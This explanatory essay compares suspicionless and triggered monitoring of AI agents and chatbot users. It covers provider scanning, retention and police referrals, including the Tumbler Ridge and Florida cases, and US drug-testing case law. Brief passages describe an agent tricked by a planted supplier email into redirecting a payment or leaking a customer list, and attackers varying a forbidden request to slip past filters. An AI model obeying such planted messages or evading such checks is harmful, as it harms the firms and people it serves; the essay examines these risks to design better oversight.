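# Suspicionless and triggered monitoring of AI agents and their users

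## What is the difference between scanning everything and waiting for a trigger?

Companies that build AI agents, and organisations that use them, monitor what the agents do and what people ask of them. Suspicionless monitoring examines the activity of everyone in a group without a reason to suspect any one of them. Triggered monitoring examines a particular agent, user or session only after a stated sign of trouble. Airport security is suspicionless because every passenger goes through the same check. A police search of a house is triggered because the officers first need facts that point to that house. American courts have spent decades deciding when each approach is acceptable, in cases about drug tests, road checkpoints and warrants, and the standards they developed can also help judge how companies monitor AI.

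### Agents and the people around them

An AI agent is an AI model that can take actions, whereas a chatbot mostly holds a conversation. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide led by the UK AI Security Institute, defines an agent as a system that pursues goals autonomously. The agent uses tools such as a web browser, makes successive decisions in a loop, and determines for itself how to do the task. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents. To be included, each had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, change things on a computer as well as read them, and handle loosely worded instructions.

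How the harm comes about matters most for monitoring. A chatbot usually does damage through a person who acts on its output, as Staufer and colleagues point out, while an agent can do damage directly, for instance by breaking into a website. There is often some time between a chatbot's output and the harm, but there may be none when an agent acts.

Four parties have a stake in the monitoring. The provider is the company that runs the AI model. The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to work, such as an employer or an app maker. The user is the person who gives the agent its instructions. Outsiders are people who never chose to deal with the agent but whose data it touches, such as a customer who writes to a shop or a supplier who sends an invoice. These roles can overlap. For example, a provider that uses its own agent in its accounts department is also a deployer. The European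 Union's AI Act gives providers and deployers different duties, and *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that each organisation has to decide for itself which of the two it is.

Outsiders usually know the least about who monitors an agent. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents in their index do not, by default, disclose to users or third parties that they are AI. Someone who doesn't know that an agent is handling an email is unlikely to know who monitors that agent.

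### Four stages of monitoring

People use the word "monitoring" for several different activities, and it helps to take them in the order in which they happen.

1. **Keeping records.** Dubois and colleagues use "log" for any record that an AI system's use generates: the user's messages, the model's replies and reasoning, its tool calls, the results that come back, and details such as times and error codes.
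2. **Scanning.** A scan is an automated check of activity by software, with no person reading it. The software may search for fixed phrases, or it may be another language model that judges what it finds. It can run live, while the agent works, or later over stored logs.
3. **Human review.** A person reads the content of a session.
4. **Acting on what turns up.** The company may block a step, suspend or ban an account, or make a referral, which means passing a user's information to the police on its own initiative.

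Each stage can be suspicionless or triggered, regardless of the others. A firm can log every session, or start logging an account only after a complaint about it. It can scan all logs, or only those of an account already in question. Its reviewers can read a random sample of sessions, which requires no suspicion, or only the sessions a scanner has flagged. The last stage can also be suspicionless, for example if a manager must approve every payment before it goes out.

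Existing systems combine the two. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since June 2026 for its most capable models, commits the company to keeping all prompts and outputs for 30 days and running automated checks for misuse. Staff cannot read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can access them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar process for ChatGPT. Automated systems look for worrying activity at scale, trained staff assess what the systems flag, and the company then bans accounts or, where it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, notifies the police. In both cases the scan is suspicionless and the reading is triggered. A promise that people read only flagged conversations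 therefore limits human review, but the automated scan still covers every user.

Dubois and colleagues call reading every transcript impractical for large collections of logs. Having a person approve every action raises a different problem. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems in use. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a firm that tried to comply by sending each agent action to a human reviewer would satisfy the letter of the article but defeat its purpose.

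The AI Act separates the first stage from the rest. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, and *Agentic process evidence* stresses that keeping a log does not fulfil the separate duty of oversight in Article 14. (An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.) Even a complete log cannot stop anything while the agent is running if no software or person checks it, though it may explain a great deal afterwards.

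### One payment under two designs

In a hypothetical example, a builders' merchant lets an agent read its shared inbox and pay its bills. Each day the inbox receives 200 messages and the agent makes 15 payments. The merchant is the deployer, the finance manager who instructs the agent is the user, and the customers and suppliers who write in are outsiders. On the agent's twentieth working day, a message arrives, apparently from a timber supplier, with new bank details. The agent updates its file and prepares to send £18,000 to an account that the merchant has never paid. Unless something stops the payment, the merchant won't discover the fraud until the real supplier phones six weeks later to ask for its money.

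Suppose first that the merchant scans everything. It logs all activity, and a live scanner checks every message and payment. If the scanner flags the changed bank details as a sign of fraud, it holds the payment before the money leaves. By then it has checked about 4,000 messages. Nearly all are about deliveries and invoices, but a few are about a customer's debts or an employee's sick leave. The finance manager reads only the exchange with the timber supplier.

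Now suppose that the merchant waits for a trigger, meaning a fact that can be put into words and that justifies a closer look at one case. The obvious trigger here is a payment to an account that is not on the list of known payees. The payment software compares each transfer with the list and holds the £18,000 at the same moment as the live scanner would have. Until then, the firm has not monitored any messages, although the agent has read them all as part of its job. After the hold, the firm scans the exchange with the timber supplier and has the finance manager read it.

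A firm with no such rule has to rely on a complaint from outside, and it does much worse.

| | Live scan of everything | Trigger: payment to an unknown account | Trigger: outside complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the firm notices | Before the money leaves, if the scanner recognises the fraud | Before the money leaves | Six weeks later |
| Messages scanned by then | About 4,000 | None | None |
| Payments checked by then | 300 | 300 | None |
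| What a person then reads | The timber supplier's exchange | The timber supplier's exchange | The same exchange, if the firm still has it |

The payee rule is clearly better for this fraud, though comparing every payment with a list is itself a small suspicionless check. A trigger has to come from either a limited check on everyone or a person's complaint. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists both sources, automated detection and reports from users. The merchant benefits from the payee rule's narrow scope, since software examines only the 300 payments, not the 4,000 messages.

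The rule also catches only what its author foresaw. If the false message had instead tricked the agent into emailing the customer list to a stranger, there would have been no payment to trigger the rule. A scanner that covered all messages might have caught this. But it could also have missed the bank fraud, in which case it would have scanned 10,000 messages and the merchant would still have learned of the loss from the supplier's phone call.

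Timing and records matter as much as the choice of design. If the scanner runs overnight instead of live, it flags the transfer hours after it happens. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises the AI Act's oversight article for assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and can halt or reverse what it does. Triggered reading also usually depends on suspicionless record-keeping. If the merchant deletes its logs after 30 days, it has nothing to read when a complaint comes in after six weeks.

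*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a purchasing agent. Routine reorders go through without a person, while a multi-year exclusive contract above the agent's limit goes to the procurement director, who sees the terms, the evidence and the rule that required the referral. An audit trail also covers the routine work, and patterns that build up in it can act as a trigger. If the agent repeatedly comes close to disclosing confidential information in talks with new suppliers over a quarter, the system can lower the agent's spending authority or require human review for all such suppliers, even though no single negotiation would have justified that.

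### The legal vocabulary

The first half of the Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution protects people and their houses, papers and effects against unreasonable searches and seizures, and the second half sets out what a warrant must contain. Justia's *Fourth Amendment of the U.S. Constitution* prints the full sentence.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains that a *search* takes place when the government physically intrudes on a protected area to get information or when, even without physical intrusion, it violates an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) reports that in *Chatrie*, decided in June 2026, the Court held six to three that police conducted a search when they obtained about two hours of a man's phone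 location records from Google.

A *warrant* is a judge's or magistrate's advance permission to search. The Congressional Research Service's *Fourth Amendment Search Warrant Requirements* (2026) sets out what officers need to get one. They must show *probable cause*, roughly a fair probability that evidence of a crime is in the place they want to search. The Supreme Court has declined to define this as a percentage, and it does not require officers to show that they are more likely right than wrong. The warrant must also have *particularity*, which means it states exactly where officers may search and what they may seize. *Reasonable suspicion* is a lower standard, enough for a brief stop in the street, but an officer must still be able to name the facts behind it.

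Both standards call for *individualised suspicion*, meaning specific facts that point to a particular person rather than a group. In the Supreme Court's *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), Justice O'Connor wrote that a search or seizure is "ordinarily unreasonable" without it, and described the exceptions as limited. One exception, "special needs", covers some programmes with a purpose beyond ordinary crime control, such as drug tests for railway workers after an accident.

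Friedman and Stein (2016), in *Redefining What's "Reasonable"*, explain why suspicion should be the starting point. They argue that the main purpose of the Fourth Amendment is to prevent arbitrary searches, and that the government must always be able to answer the target's question, "Why me?" In an investigation, the government can point to the facts against the suspect. At an airport there is no suspect, so it must answer that everyone goes through the same check or that a truly random process picks who does. Friedman and Stein use the term "generality" for both safeguards. If a search has neither cause nor generality, officials can pick its target on a whim.

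These cases don't bind the builders' merchant. The amendment constrains only government action, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet* (2022) explains, and a private company's voluntary search typically falls outside it unless the company is acting as the government's instrument. For private monitoring, the cases are useful mainly as a source of tests. The merchant's payee rule passes Friedman and Stein's test because the firm can tell the timber supplier why it opened that exchange. A scanner that treats every message alike also passes. A manager who opens one colleague's sessions out of dislike fails, because the manager has no good reason for singling out that colleague and isn't treating everyone alike.

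### Three measures for comparing designs

*Coverage* is the share of harmful events that a design detects, and how early it detects them. Broad scanning has the clearest advantage when no single event looks wrong. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden request, hoping one will get through. The attack is visible only when software can compare many requests, so a trigger that checks one request at a time may never fire.

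*Room for abuse* is how the people who run the monitoring could use it beyond its stated purpose. Scanning everything tends to leave a store of everyone's messages, which a curious employee or later management could use for other purposes. Triggered monitoring collects less, but someone decides what counts as a trigger, and a vague one such as "unusual behaviour" gives that person a pretext to look at almost anyone.

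*Legitimacy in the eyes of those monitored* is whether the people being monitored accept the monitoring as fair. Court rulings are a poor guide to this. Friedman and Stein cite a 1993 study by Christopher Slobogin and Joseph Schumacher, who found little relationship between how intrusive the Supreme Court considers various searches and how intrusive citizens consider them. A company that wants to know whether its users consider a scan minor will have to ask them. The merchant's staff might accept a check on payments but object to software that goes through their messages about sick leave. Its customers may not know that there is an agent at all, and they have had no chance to object.

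## How do AI companies monitor their users now, and when do they call the police?

OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude, report a small number of flagged conversations to the police. Neither company has published its exact threshold for doing so. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user in British Columbia without telling the police, and eight months later that user killed eight people. In September 2026, according to an arrest report, Anthropic alerted the police to a user in Florida. She faces a felony charge over messages to the chatbot, which she says she uses like a diary.

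### What the software looks for

OpenAI said in its April 2026 statement on community safety that it checks both what users write and how they behave. Its tools include classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories such as threats, and reasoning models, which can analyze a passage at more length. It also uses blocklists and hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of a file with those of known illegal material. OpenAI has also worked on ChatGPT's ability to notice warning signs that build up over a long conversation, even when no single message looks alarming. The company had admitted in 2025 that its safeguards may weaken in long chats, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*.

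Anthropic has published less about how it detects threats. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) describes hash-matching and a classifier for images of child sexual abuse, but the most specific public description of how it detects threats of violence comes from the police. According to Constantin (2026), *Florida woman arrested after Anthropic reported her Claude chat to police*, investigators said that the platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content, and that a human team receives the severe cases.

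OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*).

Most enforcement stops at a ban. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, but that total covers every kind of breach, including use from countries where the company doesn't offer Claude, so it is a poor measure of violent use. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same months and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. Nobody outside the company can tell how many users who never appealed had also done nothing wrong. Anthropic publishes the number of reports it makes to the American clearing house for child abuse material (15,079 in those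 six months), but not the number of referrals it makes to the police.

### How long the companies keep messages

At Anthropic, a flag greatly lengthens the life of a conversation. The company sets out the periods for consumers in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and for businesses in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

| Type of account | Ordinary conversations | Conversations that software flags as breaking the usage policy |
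|---|---|---|
| Consumer (Claude Free, Pro and Max) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Text for up to 2 years, safety scores for up to 7 years |
| Business chat (such as Claude for Work) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Text for up to 2 years, safety scores for up to 7 years |
| API (direct access for developers) | Up to 30 days, or as the customer and Anthropic agree | Text for up to 2 years, safety scores for up to 7 years |

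Consumers who let Anthropic train on their chats also allow it to keep them, in de-identified form, for up to five years.

An automated flag is enough to start the longer retention periods, even if no person confirms it. The score can also outlast the text by five years. During that time, Anthropic may hold a record that software judged a session to be a violation, without the text needed to check that judgement. A user flagged over a crime novel would then have trouble proving that the text was fiction.

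Business customers who use Anthropic's API can negotiate a zero-retention agreement, under which the company doesn't keep ordinary prompts and outputs, though it reserves the right to keep data for longer to enforce its usage policy. Its retention rules don't exempt businesses from the safety scan. Anthropic has also committed to keeping all prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, which appears to leave little room for zero retention on those models.

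OpenAI's April statement describes limits on what reviewers can access and requires them to work in secure systems, but it gives no retention period for flagged conversations.

### What takes a case from a reviewer to the police

An OpenAI reviewer who opens a flagged conversation also looks at the surrounding messages and the account's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case. OpenAI can extend a ban to the same person's other accounts, and the user can appeal. In a limited number of cases, staff investigate further and assess the risk using what OpenAI calls "structured criteria". If they find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies the police.

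OpenAI has published that phrase but not the criteria behind it, though it says a conversation can meet the test even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon or a date. In 2025 the wording was "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*.

CADE reported that OpenAI, citing users' privacy, said in 2025 that it did not automatically refer suicidal users to the police. ChatGPT shows these users crisis helplines, and OpenAI may alert a teenager's parents if their accounts are linked. The parents receive only the information they need to support their child and cannot read the conversations.

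Anthropic's published wording is looser. Under the privacy policy in force since 10 September 2026, the company may give personal data to law enforcement if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property", Constantin reports. The harm need not be imminent, and damage to property can be enough. The policy permits these disclosures, but users can't tell from it when Anthropic's staff will make them.

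Critics noticed this language when Anthropic published an earlier version, effective from July. *Anthropic’s new privacy policy* (2026), a short anonymous post, objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as a "good-faith belief" and as "reasonably necessary", and that a hostile government could stretch categories such as "serious harm" and "illegal activity" to cover protest or journalism. The worry is reasonable, but the power was not new. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reproduces older wording that let Anthropic disclose data if it judged this necessary to protect anyone's health and safety. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* described the July change as added clarity about sharing data with third parties, and said that the July updates applied only to consumer accounts.

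Anthropic promises to be stricter about government requests. It requires valid legal process, such as a warrant or subpoena, unless it believes there is an emergency in which quick disclosure may avert imminent physical harm or death. For business accounts, it generally sends the requester to the customer first. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) suggests that the emergency exception explains the Florida case. But that exception covers how Anthropic answers requests, and in Florida the company reportedly approached the police itself, so the privacy policy fits the case better. Anthropic can therefore volunteer, on its own good-faith belief, a chat that an officer would normally need a warrant or subpoena to read.

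Companies have a reason to keep some of this secret. If they published the exact phrases or scores that lead to a referral, people planning violence could word their messages to avoid detection. But companies also withhold details that wouldn't help anyone do this. Anthropic, for example, could state whether a threat must be imminent and who has to approve a referral.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then shot and killed five students aged 11 to 13 and a staff member at her former school before killing herself. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) takes this account from the province's court filing.

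Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that its automated system had detected the attacker's account in June 2025, and that human reviewers had then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". After the police released the attacker's name, the company found that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. It reported that account to the police.

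O'Leary also conceded in the letter that, under its newer criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered it today. She dated the work with outside experts on those criteria to "several months ago", which means it began before the attack. But she didn't mention any re-examination of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. A company that lowers its threshold could apply the new criteria to the flagged conversations it still holds. In this case, that might have brought the account to the police before the attack.

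British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 21 September 2026 in federal court in San Francisco. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) describes the 39-page complaint. The province wants OpenAI to pay public costs such as policing, health care, and demolishing and replacing the school, though it names no figure. It also wants the court to order the company to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence.

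OpenAI and the province agree that the company flagged the account, that people reviewed it, and that nobody told the police. They disagree about what happened inside the company. The province alleges that reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that OpenAI's leadership declined. According to Tech Times UK, the province bases this on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal* and on whistleblowers. The province also alleges that OpenAI deactivated the account but did not permanently block the user.

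No court has tested any of this. The suit was the 38th about Tumbler Ridge in that court by Sharma's count, after seven by families in April and thirty more on 2 September. Its eight claims have the same headings as the first eight in one of the April suits, which shows that the lawyers share a legal theory but not how strong their evidence is. As of 22 September, OpenAI had not responded on the merits in any of the cases. It wants them heard in British Columbia, but the province's attorney general says they belong in California because the company made its decision at its headquarters there. The province plans to amend its complaint once OpenAI hands over the chat logs, which may show what the reviewers saw.

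### The Florida arrest

The Florida case moved much faster. At 5:10 in the morning on 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman from Bonita Springs allegedly told Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office right away. At 1:07 the next morning, she allegedly wrote that this was the last chance and that she had got a new gun that day. Dellinger gives the times and wording, which come from the arrest report.

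According to the same report, Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and a human review team judged them serious and alerted law enforcement. Deputies arrested the woman at her home, and court records list a felony charge filed on 30 September, four days after the first message. The offence carries up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The court set her arraignment for 2 November. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not confirmed the case, so the public account of its role comes from what investigators wrote.

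The sheriff, Carmine Marceno, told a local television station that the woman said she uses AI like a "diary". That remark could matter in court. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry* (2026) explains that the Florida statute applies to written threats of killing, mass shooting or terrorism only if the writer makes them in a way that another person may view. Prosecutors could argue that Anthropic's reviewers meet this condition, since the company tells users that staff may read flagged chats. The defence could answer that she was writing to a machine and expected no reader.

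If the prosecution won on that point, a provider's monitoring would both uncover the offence and supply one of its elements, because the same words in a paper diary, or in a model running on the woman's own laptop, would have had no other reader. Users would then have good reason to care whether a company's staff can open their conversations, even if staff almost never do.

### What the figure of 200 referrals leaves out

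In *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, Downing (2026) counted the Florida conversation as at least the third of its kind to reach the police since August. The true number is far higher, since OpenAI disclosed on 30 October that it alone had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not name the countries or agencies involved, or report how many referrals led to an arrest or charge. It gave no total for any earlier quarter, so the public can't tell whether referrals are rising. It also did not say how many conversations the cases came from. If its staff had reviewed 400 flagged conversations, 200 referrals would mean they sent half of them to the police, but if they had reviewed 400,000, it would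 be one in 2,000.

OpenAI now seems to contact the authorities about its users more often than the authorities ask it for the content of users' chats. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 government requests for the content of users' data between January and June 2026, about 24 a month. In the following quarter, OpenAI made more than 66 referrals a month. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and one request may cover several accounts.

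OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to news reports about two cases. In one, police accused a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil of discussing plans over two months to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. A court released the man after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

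The other report covers a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. This appears to be the case described in OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), in which a man allegedly typed detailed plans to kill his former girlfriend. The Daily Wire reports that he was also harassing her in real life, and that a deputy who read two months of his messages saw a pattern of rehearsal and planning.

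In both cases investigators reportedly received only what the user had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The Brazilian lawyer has made this part of the defence, with some reason, since without the replies a reader may not be able to tell whether the user was planning a crime, playing a part in a story or answering a leading question from the model. OpenAI's reviewers look at context because automated flags can miss intent. The police need the same context, and the company could send them the replies too.

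More data may come in early 2027, when OpenAI plans to publish the first of its twice-yearly Community Safety Reports. Rijo notes that OpenAI has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to any particular measure. The most useful measures would be the number of flags, human reviews and referrals to the police, and the share of referrals in which the police found no real threat.

### When the threshold is too high or too low

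Tumbler Ridge is the obvious example of a threshold set too high. In June 2025, OpenAI required credible and *imminent* planning before it would call the police, and the attack was still eight months away. Some people who commit mass violence prepare for months, and a provider that waits for imminence may see only the early preparations. The ban made this worse because OpenAI could no longer monitor the flagged account, while the user carried on with another. Nobody outside the company knew there was anything to watch for.

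Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. This account is publicly known because of what its owner did, but the public doesn't know how many similar accounts OpenAI flagged that month whose owners never hurt anyone. Without that number, we can't tell how many innocent people OpenAI would have reported to the police under a lower threshold. The police also might not have been able to stop the attack, since a warning in June 2025 would have given them a reason to visit but perhaps no grounds for an arrest.

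The Florida arrest is a weaker example of the opposite error than it first appears. The messages, as reported, named a target, a weapon and a time, so they would probably have met even OpenAI's stricter 2025 test. The woman had attacked nobody 20 hours after threatening to attack at once, which is consistent with venting anger. But the second message mentioned a new gun, and a reviewer who could not check this could hardly ignore it.

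The case does show that a company has little control over what happens after it calls the police. Anthropic may have wanted someone to check on a person in distress, but the police treated the message as a felony. A provider that sets its threshold as though a referral were only a welfare check will underestimate the harm of a mistake. A referral can put someone in custody without a conviction, as it did the Brazilian farmer, who was held for 54 days.

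Public pressure mostly pushes companies towards referring users to the police. A missed attack brings lawsuits and a summons from ministers, whereas a mistaken referral may be known only to the user, a few officers and perhaps a lawyer. The changes that O'Leary described all made referral easier, which is unsurprising after Tumbler Ridge. Figures on mistaken referrals are worth having, because without them the company will keep hearing only about the attacks it missed.

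Companies also have responses that are less severe for the user than a visit from armed officers. OpenAI can end a chat or pause an account, and since July 2026 it has told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. In April it announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact for it to notify. It makes sense to use these measures at a low threshold and call the police only when a reviewer can point to signs of a real plan. Banning a user for violence and doing nothing more, as happened in June 2025, should be rare, because the danger remains and people know less about it.

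### Should the law require a warning?

American law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The province's lead claim depends on an exception, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. A patient had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The court held that a therapist who recognises such a danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, for example by warning her or the police. It based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient.

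No court has applied that duty to an AI company, as Sharma notes, and the comparison with therapists is imperfect. Some people confide in ChatGPT as they might in a therapist, but a therapist has clinical training and knows the patient, while an OpenAI reviewer has a transcript from one of hundreds of millions of users. *Tarasoff* also concerned one identifiable victim, and it isn't publicly known whether the attacker's chats pointed to anyone in particular. In a separate California suit that may be closer on that point, a stalking victim alleges that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

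Supporters of a legal duty can point out that by the time it would apply, the company has already scanned the conversation and a person has read it. The user has already lost that privacy, so the duty affects only whether anyone in danger benefits. If the province's account is right, executives overruled safety staff who had seen the risk, which a legal duty would have made much harder. A duty would also replace each company's private test with one that courts explain in public. OpenAI would struggle to call such a duty unworkable, since it has said that it would refer the same account to the police today.

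The main objection is that a company could owe millions for failing to warn but would probably owe nothing for reporting a harmless user, such as a novelist. Its lawyers would therefore tell reviewers to refer every doubtful case. The police would receive more reports of lower quality, and people with violent thoughts might stop mentioning them to a system that could steer them towards help.

The reporting of child abuse images, which American law already requires, is a weak precedent for reporting threats. Hash-matching produced 12,614 of Anthropic's 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, and a match with a known image leaves little to interpret. Threats can't be identified this way, so someone has to judge what the writer meant.

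A duty could also lead companies to monitor more or less, depending on what triggers it. If it covered every danger that a company *should* have noticed, providers would have to scan and read more to protect themselves, and the courts would in effect be ordering suspicionless monitoring. If it covered only what staff actually knew, a cautious company might have them read less. The province's separate claim of negligent undertaking alleges that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly. That claim has a similar flaw, because a company could avoid this liability by promising less.

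A narrow duty would avoid most of these problems. It would apply only when a human reviewer has concluded that a user poses a credible threat of serious violence. The law would also protect a company from liability for an honest decision either way, if the company recorded its reasons. Companies might still cut back on review, so the law would have to require a basic level of it for the most serious flags. A legislature is better placed than a jury to write such rules. British Columbia has statutes for recovering public money from tobacco and opioid companies, but its suit against OpenAI relies on California's common law. The province's attorney general has separately proposed changes to Canada's Criminal Code.

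Whether even the narrow duty would have applied in June 2025 depends on what the reviewers concluded, which the parties dispute. If the reviewers found the threat credible and asked to call the police, OpenAI would have had to warn the police. If they found no credible and imminent planning, as O'Leary wrote, OpenAI might not have owed a warning.

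## Why do courts allow drug tests without suspicion, and when do they refuse?

American courts have allowed drug tests of railway crews, customs officers and school pupils whom nobody suspected of taking drugs. They have refused to allow such tests of candidates for public office, because the state could not show a real danger, and of pregnant hospital patients, because the hospital passed the results to the police. AI companies also examine many people they have no reason to suspect, and sometimes pass what they find to the police.

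### Where the special-needs doctrine came from

The doctrine behind these tests began with a housing inspection case, *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). In 1963, the manager of a San Francisco building told an inspector on a routine annual visit that a tenant was living on the ground floor, apparently against the terms of the permit. The tenant repeatedly refused to let inspectors in without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the inspectors needed a warrant, but it made this kind of warrant much easier to get. The city needed only good reasons for inspecting the area, such as the age and condition of the buildings, rather than facts about his flat in particular.

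Justice White reached this result by weighing the need for the search against the invasion of privacy. Faulty wiring can't be seen from the street, and even the occupant may not know about it, so the city could enforce its code only by inspecting every building. The inspections were also "neither personal in nature nor aimed at the discovery of evidence of crime". White wrote that police looking for stolen goods, by contrast, could not justify searching a whole city.

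The phrase "special needs" comes from a school case, *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985). A teacher caught a 14-year-old girl smoking in a bathroom. An assistant vice-principal searched her purse for cigarettes and found marijuana and signs that she was selling it, which the school turned over to the police. The Court upheld the search because the school had reasonable suspicion, although it had neither a warrant nor probable cause. Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but thought the majority had been too quick to weigh the competing interests itself. He would have let courts do so only in exceptional circumstances, where "special needs, beyond the normal need for law enforcement" make a warrant and probable cause impracticable.

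Blackmun meant the phrase as a restriction, but four years later a majority of the Court used it to approve searches without individualised suspicion.

### How courts weigh a testing programme

In the drug-testing cases, courts work through roughly five questions.

1. Does the programme serve a purpose beyond ordinary crime control? If it doesn't, there is nothing to weigh, and officials generally need a warrant or at least individualised suspicion.
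2. How strong is the need? This depends on how bad the harm would be and on whether there is evidence that it happens in the group being tested.
3. How much privacy can these people reasonably expect? A soldier can expect less than a hospital patient.
4. How intrusive is the test? Judges look at how officials collect the sample, what the laboratory can learn from it, and who sees the result.
5. Would the programme still work if officials had to suspect someone first?

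The Court has never said how much weight to give each answer, so judges who agree about the facts of a programme can still disagree about whether it is lawful.

### Railway crews after accidents

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) illustrates the full balance. In 1985 the Federal Railroad Administration ordered railways to take blood and urine samples from every crew member directly involved in a major accident, such as one that killed someone. Other rules allowed but did not require railways to give breath or urine tests after certain safety violations, including excessive speeding.

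The railways were private companies, so the Court first had to decide whether the Fourth Amendment applied. It clearly applied to the compulsory tests, since a railway that carried them out was acting on government orders. The optional tests were a harder case, but the Court treated them as government searches too, because the government had done much more than permit them. Its rules overrode state laws and union agreements that might have prevented testing. They also forbade railways to bargain away their power to test, gave the agency a right to some of the samples and results, and barred any worker who refused a test from safety-sensitive duties.

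The Court then upheld all the tests by seven votes to two. The tests' stated purpose was to prevent accidents, and the agency had strong evidence of the danger. Between 1975 and 1983, workers impaired by alcohol or drugs had caused 45 train accidents and incidents, which killed 34 people. A 1979 study of seven railways estimated that one worker in eight had drunk on duty at least once that year. The workers could also expect less privacy than most people because they had chosen a heavily regulated industry, where many already had regular medical examinations.

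Urine tests troubled the Court more than breath tests because urine can reveal epilepsy, pregnancy or diabetes, while a breath test shows only how much alcohol is in the blood. But the rules did not allow railways to use the samples to look for such conditions.

Requiring suspicion would have defeated the purpose of the tests. Impaired workers seldom show signs that supervisors would notice, the scene of a crash is chaotic, and the body breaks down alcohol while investigators look for clues. The Court also thought a warrant would add little. The rules left supervisors so little choice about whom to test that a magistrate would have had almost nothing to decide.

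The testing in *Skinner* has features of both triggered and suspicionless monitoring. An accident triggers the test but gives no reason to suspect any particular member of the crew. A firm could monitor AI agents the same way. If someone deleted a customer database, for example, the firm might examine the logs of every agent that had access to it, without first suspecting one of them.

Justice Stevens voted to uphold the tests but doubted that they would deter anyone. He wrote that few people go to work expecting a major accident, and that someone who isn't deterred by the risk of injury is unlikely to worry about a test afterwards. Justice Marshall, dissenting, shared this doubt but objected more fundamentally that the Court had previously required some suspicion before the police could force one driver to give blood. He could not see why testing many people should require less.

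Friedman and Stein's point about generality is the best answer, but treating everyone alike doesn't make the needle less intrusive for each person.

Marshall also pointed out that no rule stopped the agency from giving test results to prosecutors. The majority replied in a footnote that nobody had shown this happened, and left open how it would rule if the practice became routine.

### Five positive tests in 3,600

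On the same day, in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Von Raab*, the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold urine tests for customs employees who wanted posts that involved intercepting drugs or carrying a gun. The Customs Service had no known drug problem, and its commissioner believed it was "largely drug-free". Of the first 3,600 employees tested, no more than five were positive.

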